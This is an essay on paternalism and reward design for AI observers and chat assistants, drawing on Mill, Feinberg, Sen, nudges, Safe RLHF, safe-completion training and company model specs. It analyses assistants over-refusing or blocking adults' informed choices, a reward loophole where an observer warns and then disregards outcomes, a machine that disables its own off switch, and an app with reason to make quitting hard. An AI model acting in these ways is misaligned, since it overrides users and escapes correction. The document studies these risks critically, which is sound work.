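Non-obstruction also handles commitments better than a count of bits. If having a child is a goal in $G$, an observer that makes having one harder fails the condition, and no number of extra vacations can make up for that. Non-obstruction compares goals one at a time, so listing one goal in more detail doesn't change how much the others count.

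An observer that never intervenes also satisfies non-obstruction, so the condition can't replace a reward for preventing harm, but it could constrain one. The observer would then prevent as much harm as it could without making any goal in $G$ harder to achieve.

This constraint can be very strict. Suppose a path to a viewpoint gives walkers a 40% chance of arriving and a 60% chance of falling. An observer may guide them along a safer path to the same viewpoint, but if there isn't one, it must not close the path, since that would reduce their chance of arriving from 40% to zero. With several people, the constraint can rule out even ordinary help. For example, an assistant must not book the last free meeting room for the manager if $G$ includes a colleague's goal of using that room and the colleague could otherwise have had it.

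Much therefore depends on what the designer puts in $G$. If $G$ includes climbing down into the pit, perhaps because some actors are cavers, even the late rule fails, but an observer that warned every actor and then let them decide would still pass.

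## When may an observer override a choice the actor understands?

A caver who climbs down into the pit has chosen what the observer is there to prevent. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using an example from the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which someone is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thinks a bystander may seize the person and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires, and they do not desire to fall into the river.

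This permission is narrow. When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks only the person can judge whether their reason for crossing is good enough, so others may warn them but not use force. He makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. The last exception could cover many phishing victims, since a warning that an account will close in an hour is meant to stop the reader from thinking.

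Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, changes the example so that the traveler speaks only Japanese and the bystander cannot explain the danger. A *soft* paternalist would hold the traveler back long enough to find out whether they know about it. If they know and still want to cross, even in order to die, the soft paternalist must let them. A *hard* paternalist thinks force is sometimes permissible even then.

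### How the intervention model arrives at a block

In the 2022 definition of an intervention problem, the actor cannot see *u* and does not want it, and actions always have their expected effects. The model therefore describes someone very like Mill's first traveler. The argument from there to a block has five premises:

1. The action will lead to *u*.
2. The actor does not know this.
3. The actor would give up the action to avoid *u*.
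4. Nobody can tell the actor in time.
5. Stopping people from doing what they would not do if they knew the facts does not override their choice.

On the grid, all five conditions hold for an ordinary actor at Y2 who is about to step into Y3, if there is no time for a warning. They do not all hold at X1, where half the shortest routes are safe and there is plenty of time to talk. Mill's view therefore supports early warnings and the late rule for blocks. Warnings would have no effect in the 2022 model, because its actor never changes plan.

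The premises fare much worse with people who know what they are doing:

| Claim | Climber on loose rock | Patient who refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons | Older person who walks without a frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action will lead to harm | False, only possible | May be true | False, only possible |
| The person does not know | False | False | False |
| The person does not want the harm | True | True | True |
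| The person would give up the action to avoid it | False | False | False |
| There is no time to explain | False | False, except in an emergency | False |

The model assumes only the third claim, which is true of all three people. Like the actor on the grid, the climber does not want to fall. But the argument depends on the actor being willing to give up the action to avoid *u*, which is a stronger condition than not wanting *u*. A model that sorts outcomes only into desirable and undesirable cannot represent this difference. It would need a third category for harms that the actor does not want but will risk for the sake of something else.

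### Does an informed choice settle the matter?

The argument for interfering even when the actor understands the choice is that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to (Arneson, 1998, *Paternalism*). Liberals reply either that a policy of interfering does more harm than good in the long run, or that it violates a right to autonomy regardless of its results.

In his version of the first reply, Mill takes a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds it desirable, or at least bearable. Suppose a climb carries a 1% risk of a harm of size 100, which is an expected harm of 1. A climber who knows this, weighs the risk well and sets off anyway must value the climb at 1 or more. Blocking them would lose at least as much as it saved, so even an observer that counts only the climber's welfare should let them go.

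Coercive paternalists doubt that people weigh risks so well. Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2012) that people often choose badly given their own goals, and that the state may stop them when doing so does more good than harm. Suppose climbers who judge the risk correctly gain 2 points on balance, while those who misjudge it lose 5. Closing the route then does more good than harm if more than about 29% of climbers misjudge the risk. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, prefers gentler measures but accepts that very strong evidence might justify bans, even to protect people from their own mistakes.

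The philosopher Joel Feinberg would not accept that percentage as a reason. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. An observer built on this principle would stop the actor briefly, explain the danger, check that the actor understands, and then step aside. A specification for language models in *SIGMA* (2026) has a similar rule.

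The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope writes that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress defend individual acts of hard paternalism but not policies. They might therefore support a doctor who overrides one patient in unusual circumstances. But a reward function is a policy, because it applies to everyone the observer watches, including those who judged the risk correctly.

Dworkin's view lies between Feinberg's and Conly's. In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, he argues that good consequences can support only a presumption against interfering, not an absolute ban on it. In Arneson's summary, Dworkin allows restrictions that improve a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. The encyclopedia gives the example of stopping people from taking a drug that would destroy their minds, which limits their autonomy now to preserve it later.

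Taken alone, this argument would justify closing every dangerous climb, since death ends all later choices. An observer that maximizes empowerment has the same fault when it discourages people from having children. The encyclopedia also gives a more selective ground for overriding a choice, which is that people would agree to it in advance if they were well informed. Many drivers who know that they neglect the future would agree to a seat belt law, but few climbers would agree to closing a mountain.

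It also matters what kind of mistake the actor is making. If someone jumps out of a window because they believe they will float, a *weak* paternalist would restrain them, because they are wrong about a fact. If they jump because they think it is important to be spontaneous, only a *strong* paternalist would restrain them, because the disagreement is about values. Ben-Moshe similarly asks in *Internal and External Paternalism* whether people's values are mistaken by their own standard or by somebody else's. An observer can often check a factual belief, but it has no comparable way to check whether spontaneity is worth the injury.

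### When the observer doubts the actor's capacity

Feinberg's test depends on the observer correctly judging whether a choice is voluntary. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which concerns AI companions and similar systems, points out that a person under coercion may state a decision firmly, and that someone who has gradually handed over their judgment may be content. It recommends looking at how the person reached the decision: whether they had real alternatives, whether their reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed.

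Those are good questions, but they could also give an observer grounds to doubt almost any choice. People whose capacity others already doubt are most at risk of having their choices overridden. In 1972, Robert Perske objected that carers kept people with intellectual disabilities so safe that they could not take ordinary risks or learn from them. He called what they were missing the *dignity of risk*, a phrase now common in disability care and care for older people.

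Under Feinberg's principle, an observer that classed all of someone's choices as nonvoluntary could block every one. The dignity of risk counts against this, because it gives risk-taking some value even when a person's understanding is incomplete. If an older person wanted to walk to the shops, the observer would offer a handrail, a better walking frame or a companion before considering a locked door. A reward function could reflect this by adding points for things the person tries, so that removing a risk always lowers the reward, even if the person never complains.

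### Can respect for choice be one term in a sum?

Observers often serve people who worry about each other's safety. A daughter's wish to keep her father's front door locked may be stronger than his wish to go out, and an observer whose reward adds up everyone's preferences would then keep him in.

Amartya Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable. Sen considered rules that turn people's preferences into a group decision and asked for two things:

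- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group does not choose the second.
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have some private matter on which their own preference decides.

No rule can satisfy both for every possible set of preferences. Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would enjoy reading it but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. The table adds invented scores:

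| Outcome | Lewd's score | Prude's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lewd reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If each person decides about their own reading, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it. But both would prefer that Prude read it instead, and that outcome also has the highest sum of scores. A sum that gives everyone's score a positive weight always satisfies the Pareto principle, so by Sen's theorem it must sometimes override a private choice.

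A designer could subtract a penalty $\varphi$ for each private choice that an outcome overrides. Lewd then gets the book if $\varphi$ is above 2. But if Lewd's delight at Prude's discomfort were worth 20 instead of 2, $\varphi$ would have to be above 20, so no fixed penalty protects Prude at every level of that delight.

The philosopher Robert Nozick therefore kept rights out of the sum. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, he holds that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" rather than rank outcomes. An observer designed this way would first remove any option that overrides a private choice, then maximize its reward over the rest. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) constructs a version of Sen's example with two people who rate a language model's answers, so an observer trained on several people's ratings could face the same conflict.

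Treating rights as strict limits can leave everyone worse off, as it does here. The usual remedy is to let people waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would be better off. Likewise, the father could ask for the door to lock at night because he knows he gets confused then.

Sen's theorem does not cover a solitary climber, because the conflict it describes arises only when people care about each other's private choices. For the climber, the case for limiting intervention rests on the right to autonomy. But the arithmetic is similar, since a large enough harm outweighs any finite penalty for overriding the climber.

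### Turning the positions into rewards

Most of these positions fit one formula with different weights:

$$R = -w_{\text{self}}\,h_{\text{self}} - w_{\text{others}}\,h_{\text{others}} - c_k.$$

Here $h_{\text{self}}$ is the expected harm to the actor, $h_{\text{others}}$ is the expected harm to other people, and $c_k$ is the reward penalty for an intervention of kind $k$. The positions differ mainly in how $w_{\text{self}}$ changes once the actor is informed and choosing freely.

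| Position | Weight on harm to an informed actor | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg | Zero | The observer may pause the actor to check |
| Dworkin | Positive if the choice would destroy later autonomy, or if the actor would have agreed to the limit beforehand | The limit must help people to run their own lives |
| Conly | Positive if the choice defeats the actor's own goals | Benefits must exceed costs |
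| Thaler and Sunstein | Positive | The observer may steer but normally not block |
| Dignity of risk | Zero, or low if understanding is incomplete | The actor's own attempts earn points |

The weight on harm to others is always positive, but not every loss should count. Mill notes that winning a competition harms the losers but gives society no reason to interfere. Distress about the actor's choice shouldn't count either. If going out is worth 10 points to the father and each of six relatives loses 2 points through worry, counting their total loss of 12 would keep him indoors. Harm to people who consented should be grouped with harm to the actor. The encyclopedia classes a ban on making cigarettes as paternalistic because the smokers accept the risk. A climber's informed partner has also accepted the risk, but a rescue team may not have.

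Designers could base the penalty for intervening on a scale from public health. In 2007 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, published a ladder of interventions that runs from monitoring and informing people, through changing defaults and incentives, to restricting and finally eliminating choice. Higher rungs need stronger justification. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) finds that the training of language models tends to set safety against autonomy and leave the responses in between unspecified, a gap the ladder would help fill.

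The next table applies six of the rungs to an email link that has a 40% chance of being fraudulent. A fraudulent page would do 100 points of harm to the reader and 20 to the reader's colleagues. The costs and success rates are invented. The last two columns add the intervention cost to the remaining harm.

| Rung | Example | Cost | Harm prevented | Total, uninformed reader | Total, informed reader |
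|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Let the link open | 0 | 0% | 48.0 | 8.0 |
| Inform | Show a warning | 0.5 | 40% | 29.3 | 8.5 |
| Change the default | Open the page in a protected window | 1.5 | 60% | 20.7 | 4.7 |
| Discourage | Impose a 30-second wait | 3 | 70% | 17.4 | 5.4 |
| Restrict | Disable the password box | 6 | 95% | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Eliminate | Block the page | 10 | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

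For an informed reader, $w_{\text{self}}$ is zero and a further warning has no effect. The observer should disable the password box for an uninformed reader, but only change the default for an informed one. If the page threatened nobody else, the observer should leave the informed reader alone.

If showing a warning is enough to make the reader count as informed, this reward has a loophole: the observer does best by warning everyone and then largely ignoring what happens to them, even if nobody reads the warning. The warning adds a penalty of 0.5 and the lowest total penalty afterwards is 4.7, so the sum is 5.2, compared with 8.4 for disabling the password box. To close the loophole, the weight should depend on whether the reader understood, and somebody other than the observer should judge that, for example by interviewing a sample of readers later.

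Giving each rung a fixed penalty can also mislead, because the same intervention can restrict some people more than others. Mill observed that a tax meant to make alcohol harder to get differs only in degree from a ban, and is a ban for people who cannot afford the higher price. Similarly, a confirmation form that takes most people ten seconds could block someone with poor eyesight. Mill preferred labels on poisons and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and purpose, because these hardly hinder an honest buyer. A mail program could similarly show a warning and record the reader's decision.

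### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a *nudge* as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Examples include putting healthy food at eye level and enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. A freedom term that counts only refusals or closed squares does not penalize nudges, so an observer would use as many as it could to get around the term.

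Critics object that people often do not notice nudges, and that many nudges exploit poor reasoning instead of improving it. In one experiment described in the encyclopedia, a picture of eyes above an office coffee machine got people to pay for more of their coffee. Most of those asked later had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying.

The encyclopedia suggests a test: a nudge limits autonomy if the person would reject it on learning about it, and it would then stop working. A designer could run this test. Suppose 60% of readers stay in the protected window by default, and 58% still do when a notice explains why the program opened it. The program should then always show the notice, because it barely reduces the effect. If only 15% stayed after seeing the notice, most of the effect would have depended on readers not knowing, and the reward should penalize the nudge much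 as it would a restriction. A study of end-of-life care found that a default worked just as well when people knew why someone had chosen it, which gives some reason for optimism.

### When the observer changes the actor

A nudge changes how options look, but an observer could go further and change how the actor values them. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models a machine that does this for people whose goals need long effort with little immediate pleasure, such as physical therapy for an injured shoulder.

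In their model, the person moves step by step toward recovery. Each session has a burden $r_b$, which is negative, and recovery has a value $r_g$. The person discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. In the simple case where every session brings one step of progress, the value of carrying on with $k$ steps left is

$$V = \gamma^{k} r_g + r_b\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With five steps left, a recovery worth 10 and a burden of −1 per step, continuing is worth 1.8 to a patient whose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and −1.6 to one whose $\gamma$ is 0.5. If quitting is worth 0, the first patient continues and the second quits.

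Before each session, the machine can do nothing, raise $\gamma$ or reduce the burden. To raise $\gamma$, an app might guide the patient to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. To reduce the burden, it might offer a badge, an encouraging message or cash. The machine could keep the second patient going by raising $\gamma$ to about 0.81 or by cutting the felt burden from 1 to about 0.16. It gains points when the patient reaches the goal, and loses points when the patient quits and each time it intervenes.

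The best policy varies with the person. For a simulated patient with a very low $\gamma$ and a heavy burden, the machine did nothing until the last step before recovery, then raised $\gamma$. For an equally shortsighted patient with a lighter burden, it intervened from the start and stopped one step before recovery.

This machine takes away no freedom if freedom is measured by refusals or by options left open. Its reward also has no term for the patient's burden, so the machine loses as many points when a patient quits because the exercises are agony as when a patient quits out of impatience. Nofshin and colleagues call a person's discounting or rewards "maladapted" when they lead away from the person's stated goal. It is to the method's credit that this standard is the person's own. But someone may state a goal in January and sensibly decide in March that a stiff shoulder is bearable, and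 the reward treats that change of mind as a failure.

Downloading such an app shows that the user agrees with its goal, but the user must also consent to its method. The app should explain what it will do, why, and how it influences the user's thinking. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), which concerns social robots, argues that people have not really consented if hidden influence produced their decision, even if they were well informed. An app therefore must not use its techniques to get the user's consent to them.

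The timing of consent also matters, because people whose values have been successfully changed tend to approve of the change. A patient whose $\gamma$ has just risen will probably be glad of it. Nofshin and colleagues assume that each effect wears off by the next step, so an app could ask again on a rest day, when the patient is back to normal. If the effects lasted, approval afterwards would prove very little, and the observer would have to rely mostly on what the person agreed to beforehand.

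Patients must also remain free to quit. Mill refused to enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, on the ground that freedom does not include the freedom to give up all further freedom. An app for shoulder exercises is a long way from slavery, but a machine that loses points whenever people leave has a reason to make leaving difficult. One repair would be

$$R = g\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reaches a goal they still endorse}] - q\,\mathbf{1}[\text{lapses without deciding to quit}] - c\,\mathbf{1}[\text{intervenes}],$$

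where $g$, $q$ and $c$ are positive. A considered decision to stop then costs the machine nothing. The app would have to tell a decision from a lapse, and should take the patient's word for it when in doubt.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Satisfying preferences is not enough, it argues, because people may prefer flattery to truth or quick answers to real understanding. It also acknowledges that a system built to improve people's lives can easily become paternalistic. To guard against this, it distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets or enforces the goals. Users who want a system that just follows instructions could choose one.

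This settles who should choose the goal, but it is less help when a person disagrees with their earlier self. A smoker may authorize an app to help them quit, then order it at midnight to leave them alone. The app would fail the smoker when they most need help if it always obeyed, and would take control of their decision if it never did. A reasonable compromise is to let the smoker decide in advance how long the app should wait before accepting such an order, up to a maximum of perhaps an hour.

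### The right to overrule the observer

All these rewards depend on estimates of risk, understanding and motive that may be wrong, so the actor also needs a way to overrule the observer. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) classifies the ways a person can intervene in what a machine is doing. The roles are reversed in an intervention problem, but the options also apply well to an actor who disagrees with an observer.

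Herrmann's main example is a car that parks itself. The driver can make it wait while small children pass, take over the steering for a while to keep the car off the soil around a tree, or change a setting for this occasion so that the car turns further from obstacles. Experimenting is a more demanding kind of intervention. An engineer who gets a warning that a pump will fail might keep a spare ready and ignore the warning to find out how reliable such warnings are.

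All of these overrides are temporary, so the user doesn't have to remember to switch the machine back on. That suits a walker who mutes an alarm on a path they know well but wants it working on the next one. But having to renew an override can wear down someone who has made a lasting decision. If it expires after ten minutes, a walker who accepts the risk of a four-hour route must renew it more than twenty times, which amounts to one of Mill's taxes. Actors should therefore be able to choose how long an override lasts.

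An actor can also have the final say without having control. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that users who can accept or reject an assistant's output do not necessarily control the action it carries out, and examines whether they can change an earlier instruction. An observer that offers only "obey" or "switch off" leaves the actor in a similar position. For example, a driver who wants the car to brake, but later, has no way to tell it that.

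The actor's right to overrule the observer should be a fixed rule, not a term in the reward. As Heitzig and Potham found, a machine that maximizes people's power may disable its own off switch because it expects to be useful, and a penalty for disobedience only raises how useful it must expect to be. If the observer cannot disable or change the override, the actor's right does not depend on anyone setting a reward weight correctly.

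An override that always works immediately would be dangerous in phishing. A phishing victim believes the page is genuine and will press "continue anyway", particularly if the attacker has told them to expect a warning. Feinberg's temporary intervention helps here, and could take the form of a one-minute pause, after which the page should open. Suppose 10% of the people who overrule a warning have misunderstood it, half of those would realize their mistake during the pause, and the page is fraudulent 40% of the time with a harm of 100. The pause then prevents an average of $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 2$ points of harm per override, so it is worthwhile if the delay does people less harm than that.

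## How do language model assistants weigh a user's choice against harm?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is an unusual observer, because it is also the tool the actor wants to use. Suppose a walker asks for help planning a four-day solo winter crossing. The assistant can write the plan as asked, write it with a warning about avalanches, suggest an easier route, or refuse. The last three are interventions.

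A refusal usually restricts freedom less than a block does. The walker can still buy a map and go, so the refusal prevents harm only if they can't manage without the assistant's help. But if the assistant is the walker's only way to book a mountain hut, its refusal blocks the route completely.

How readily an assistant refuses depends largely on how its developer combined helpfulness and safety in training. Neither helpfulness nor safety measures the user's freedom, though developers often treat helpfulness as if it did.

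### A limit on average harm

Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If a single score covers both usefulness and harm, each person comparing answers has to decide how much harm to accept for a more useful answer, and nobody can tell afterwards how much they accepted.

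Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgments. They trained a reward model $R$ on labels for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ on labels for harmfulness, then set the assistant a constrained problem:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d,$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the answer and $d$ is the limit on harm. Training alternates between improving the answers and adjusting a penalty $\lambda$ to hold the running average of the costs to the limit. Apart from a term that keeps the assistant close to its original behavior, an answer's effective score is

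$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Helpfulness and harm have equal weight when $\lambda$ is 1, and harm has 90% of the weight when $\lambda$ is 9. Tan and colleagues used the same method to hold a copilot to a target rate of overrides.

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so the assistant can offset a harmful answer to one person with harmless answers to others. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0 for harm and the limit is 0.1. The assistant meets the limit if one answer in ten scores 1 and the rest are harmless, or if one in a thousand scores 100. Its reward is highest if the harmful answers it gives are those where harmful detail adds most to helpfulness, which may well be where strangers bear the risk. The cost model gives a single number for harm, so that number reflects a difference between the walker's own risk and a risk to other people only if the people who labeled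 the answers made that distinction.

Researchers have since changed both the limit and the penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor that replaces the limit on average harm with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. The paper's own method does not change the trained model. It applies the trade-off while the model is writing, which could let a provider change the weight on harm without retraining. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable penalty with a fixed one.

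### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained its earlier models to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this approach can fail because the model's decision can depend on how the request is worded. They used two wordings to ask o3, a model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

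Their alternative, *safe-completion training*, judges the answer instead of the request. OpenAI used it for GPT-5. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to respond in one of three ways:

- answer directly, if the request is harmless;
- give general guidance without operational detail, if the topic is restricted;
- decline, with a brief reason and some alternatives, if it cannot safely help even in part.

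In the second stage, two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it supports the user's wellbeing and goals in some other way, such as by explaining a refusal and offering alternatives. The reward is the product,

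$$r = h \cdot s.$$

The table compares the product with a simple average, using invented scores for four answers to one request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Partial answer with some risky detail | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| General guidance | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

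Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a low result when either score is low. The product therefore ranks the partial answer above the dangerous one, while the average ranks them the other way around. But the product also ranks the dangerous answer above the bare refusal, by 0.18 to 0.10, because the refusal is so unhelpful. The refusal needs a helpfulness score above 0.18 to rank higher, which it can get by giving reasons and alternatives. Crediting this indirect help therefore matters for safety as well as politeness.

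The reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores within each answer, so the model can't make up for a dangerous answer to one user with a useless but safe answer to another. A model that gave half its users perfectly helpful but completely unsafe answers, and the other half perfectly safe but useless ones, would average 0.5 on both scores and receive zero reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule out this reward, because the theorem concerns products of totals over a whole policy.

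Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness while strictly keeping to the safety policy, but the product of the helpfulness and safety scores is less strict. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation, scoring 0.8 for safety, beats a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7. Vetoing unsafe answers also doesn't stop the model from risking one. If the model can't tell whether the grader will find a severe violation, an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores better on average than general guidance at 0.5, as long as the chance of a violation is below 44%.

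### Did safety and helpfulness both improve?

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a smaller model that were meant to differ only in the type of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. An automated grader scored four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

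In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and made little difference to safety when the intent was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Among answers graded safe, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and unclear prompts, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones.

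The unsafe answers that remained were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, the controlled experiment showed a small drop in safety on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think this drop consisted mainly of less serious failures.

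People outside the company judged answers to another 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Comparison | Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled experiment | Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | Judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

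This is good evidence that a model can refuse less bluntly without becoming more dangerous, but weaker evidence about users' freedom. The grader's helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1, general safety advice 2, and an answer that offers suitable alternatives 3. An answer to a malicious request can therefore score much higher while still, as intended, bringing the user no closer to what they asked for.

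GPT-5 declined to give technical details even for the wording that o3 had answered, and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers instead. A licensed firework technician would therefore get less help than before. Judging the output treats both wordings alike, but gives an honest user's apparent purpose less influence on the response.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the model's existing refusals but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. The model still blocks the request, but the user learns why and can more easily find another way to proceed.

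### What the companies' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI introduced the latest version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organized around five values, including human agency.

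The first general principle of an earlier OpenAI Spec was to maximize "helpfulness and freedom for our users" to the extent that this was safe and feasible (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include a similar promise to "maximize helpfulness and freedom, while ensuring safety". This is very close to what Weerawardhana and colleagues suggested in 2022, and it doesn't include a formula for weighing freedom against safety either.

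The newer idea of agency is more demanding. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An assistant could leave a user alone and still fail to do that, so agency is closer to positive liberty than to an absence of interference.

The table compares the two companies' rules for four situations.

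| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An adult's risky but legal choice | Weigh the person's welfare against their autonomy, and usually favor autonomy | Point out overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to the user |
| Harm to others | Weigh how likely and severe the harm is and how much difference the help would make, with a few absolute bans | Keep to firm limits that users and developers cannot change |
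| A user in crisis | Give emergency contacts or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying Claude has told it otherwise | Never encourage self-harm, delusions or mania (2025 version) |
| A user who may be a minor | Adapt to signs of youth, but do not guess someone's age from weak evidence | Put safety first and take extra care with topics such as self-harm and dangerous activities |

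When the user is a competent adult, both companies come close to soft paternalism. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. In the passage's example, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret sending it and help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as their decision. Berlin had the same worry about people who claim to speak for someone's "real" self.

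For harm to others, the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand would misuse the answer. By the same threshold rule, if a refusal takes 1 point from each of the other 999 senders, it is worthwhile if it prevents more than 999 points of harm. If refusing would prevent only a tenth of the harm because the information is easy to find elsewhere, the total harm must be above 9,990 points.

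The companies differ more in how they expect a model to reach a decision. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, contrasts the Spec's rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. The models should instead follow a *chain of command* made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. One of OpenAI's reasons is that it values human autonomy.

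Rules help a user predict when the assistant will interfere, which matters on Pettit's view of freedom, although the company can still rewrite them. Judgment should handle unforeseen cases better. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give the model little guidance on hard cases. The solo winter walker is a harder case than the angry email because someone who makes a fatal mistake cannot later regret it.

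Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI tested its models against the Spec and found that GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures cover everything in the Spec, including tone, so they don't show how often a model wrongly overrode a user. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released the October 2026 version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

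### Bringing in parents

For teenagers, an intervention can involve a parent. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes safeguards for users who say they are under 18 and for accounts with parental controls. The model takes extra care with subjects such as eating disorders, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. Under the principles, the model should also avoid condescending to teenagers or treating them as adults. The parental controls, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, can alert a parent if reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager.

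An alert to a parent blocks nothing, so a count of refusals would not include it. But it may affect a teenager's freedom more than a refusal would, because it reveals something private to a person with power over them. A teenager who expects an alert may stop confiding in the assistant, and perhaps in anyone. The penalty for an alert should include that loss, just as the penalty for a warning should include its effect on whether people heed later warnings. The penalty for an alert should also depend on the parent, since alerting an abusive parent could cause the harm the alert was supposed to prevent.

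If protecting teenagers were left entirely to parents, the least protected would often be those whose parents never set anything up. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) accepts that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents or young people, and that companies should build in safeguards by default.

### Do assistants leave people more able to choose?

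*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests six kinds of behavior that bear on a user's agency, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user, and not manipulating the user's values. Language models generate the users' messages, check that they are suitable, and grade the assistants' answers.

Support for agency was low to moderate and varied widely across developers and behaviors. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation. Models that were more capable or better at following instructions did not consistently support agency more, so developers can't assume that this support will improve as those abilities do.

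The benchmark reflects a particular view of agency. Another of its six tests rewards assistants for encouraging users to learn. That suits a student, but a parent who wants a tax form filled in has chosen not to learn about tax, and a lesson would override that choice. An assistant could therefore score well on this test by interfering more. Tests with simulated users also can't show whether a real person ends up better able to decide.

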